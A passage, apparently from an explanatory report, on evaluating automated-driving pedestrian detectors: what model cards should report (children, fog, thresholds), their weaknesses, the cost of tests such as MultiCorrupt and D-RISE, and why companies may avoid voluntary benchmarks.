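For detector B, a model card could give the 92% along with the number of pedestrians tested, the car's speed, the confidence threshold and the rule for matching boxes. It could also show the results for children separately and include B's drop in performance in fog. A shuttle operator in a dry city and a motorway truck company could reasonably reach different decisions from the same card because their needs differ.

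Cards are usually written by the developer, who can fill in every heading and still leave out the worst result. Two cards are comparable only if both companies ran the same tests, so cards need a common test procedure. They also leave the decision to the reader, who may rely on the most familiar number. An authority could reduce these problems by specifying which results every card must contain and having an independent laboratory repeat some of the tests.

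### What the tests would cost

Most of these criteria take a manageable amount of computing time. For the MultiCorrupt tests, a detector processes the nuScenes validation set 30 times, which takes about five hours at ten labelled moments a second. Explaining 1,000 images with D-RISE would take 19 to 47 hours at the speeds measured in 2020. Simulated driving tests like Schreier's take days per detector.

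The expensive parts are having annotators label ages and mobility aids, collecting real recordings from vehicles in fog and snow, and running experiments with operators, which need participants and a simulator. This work can take months, and much of it has to be repeated when the sensors change.

Minimum requirements help limit this cost because testers can start with the cheap tests and stop when a detector fails. In the invented example, an ordinary recall test would eliminate detector C before anyone had paid for a simulation or an experiment with operators. Ranking the detectors by a weighted total requires every result for every detector.

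Companies may still not take part. Even MLPerf Automotive, which measures only accuracy and speed, attracted few entries in its first round. A voluntary benchmark that also published failures to detect children and failures in fog would mean more work and more risk for companies. They will probably publish many such results only if authorities or large customers require them.
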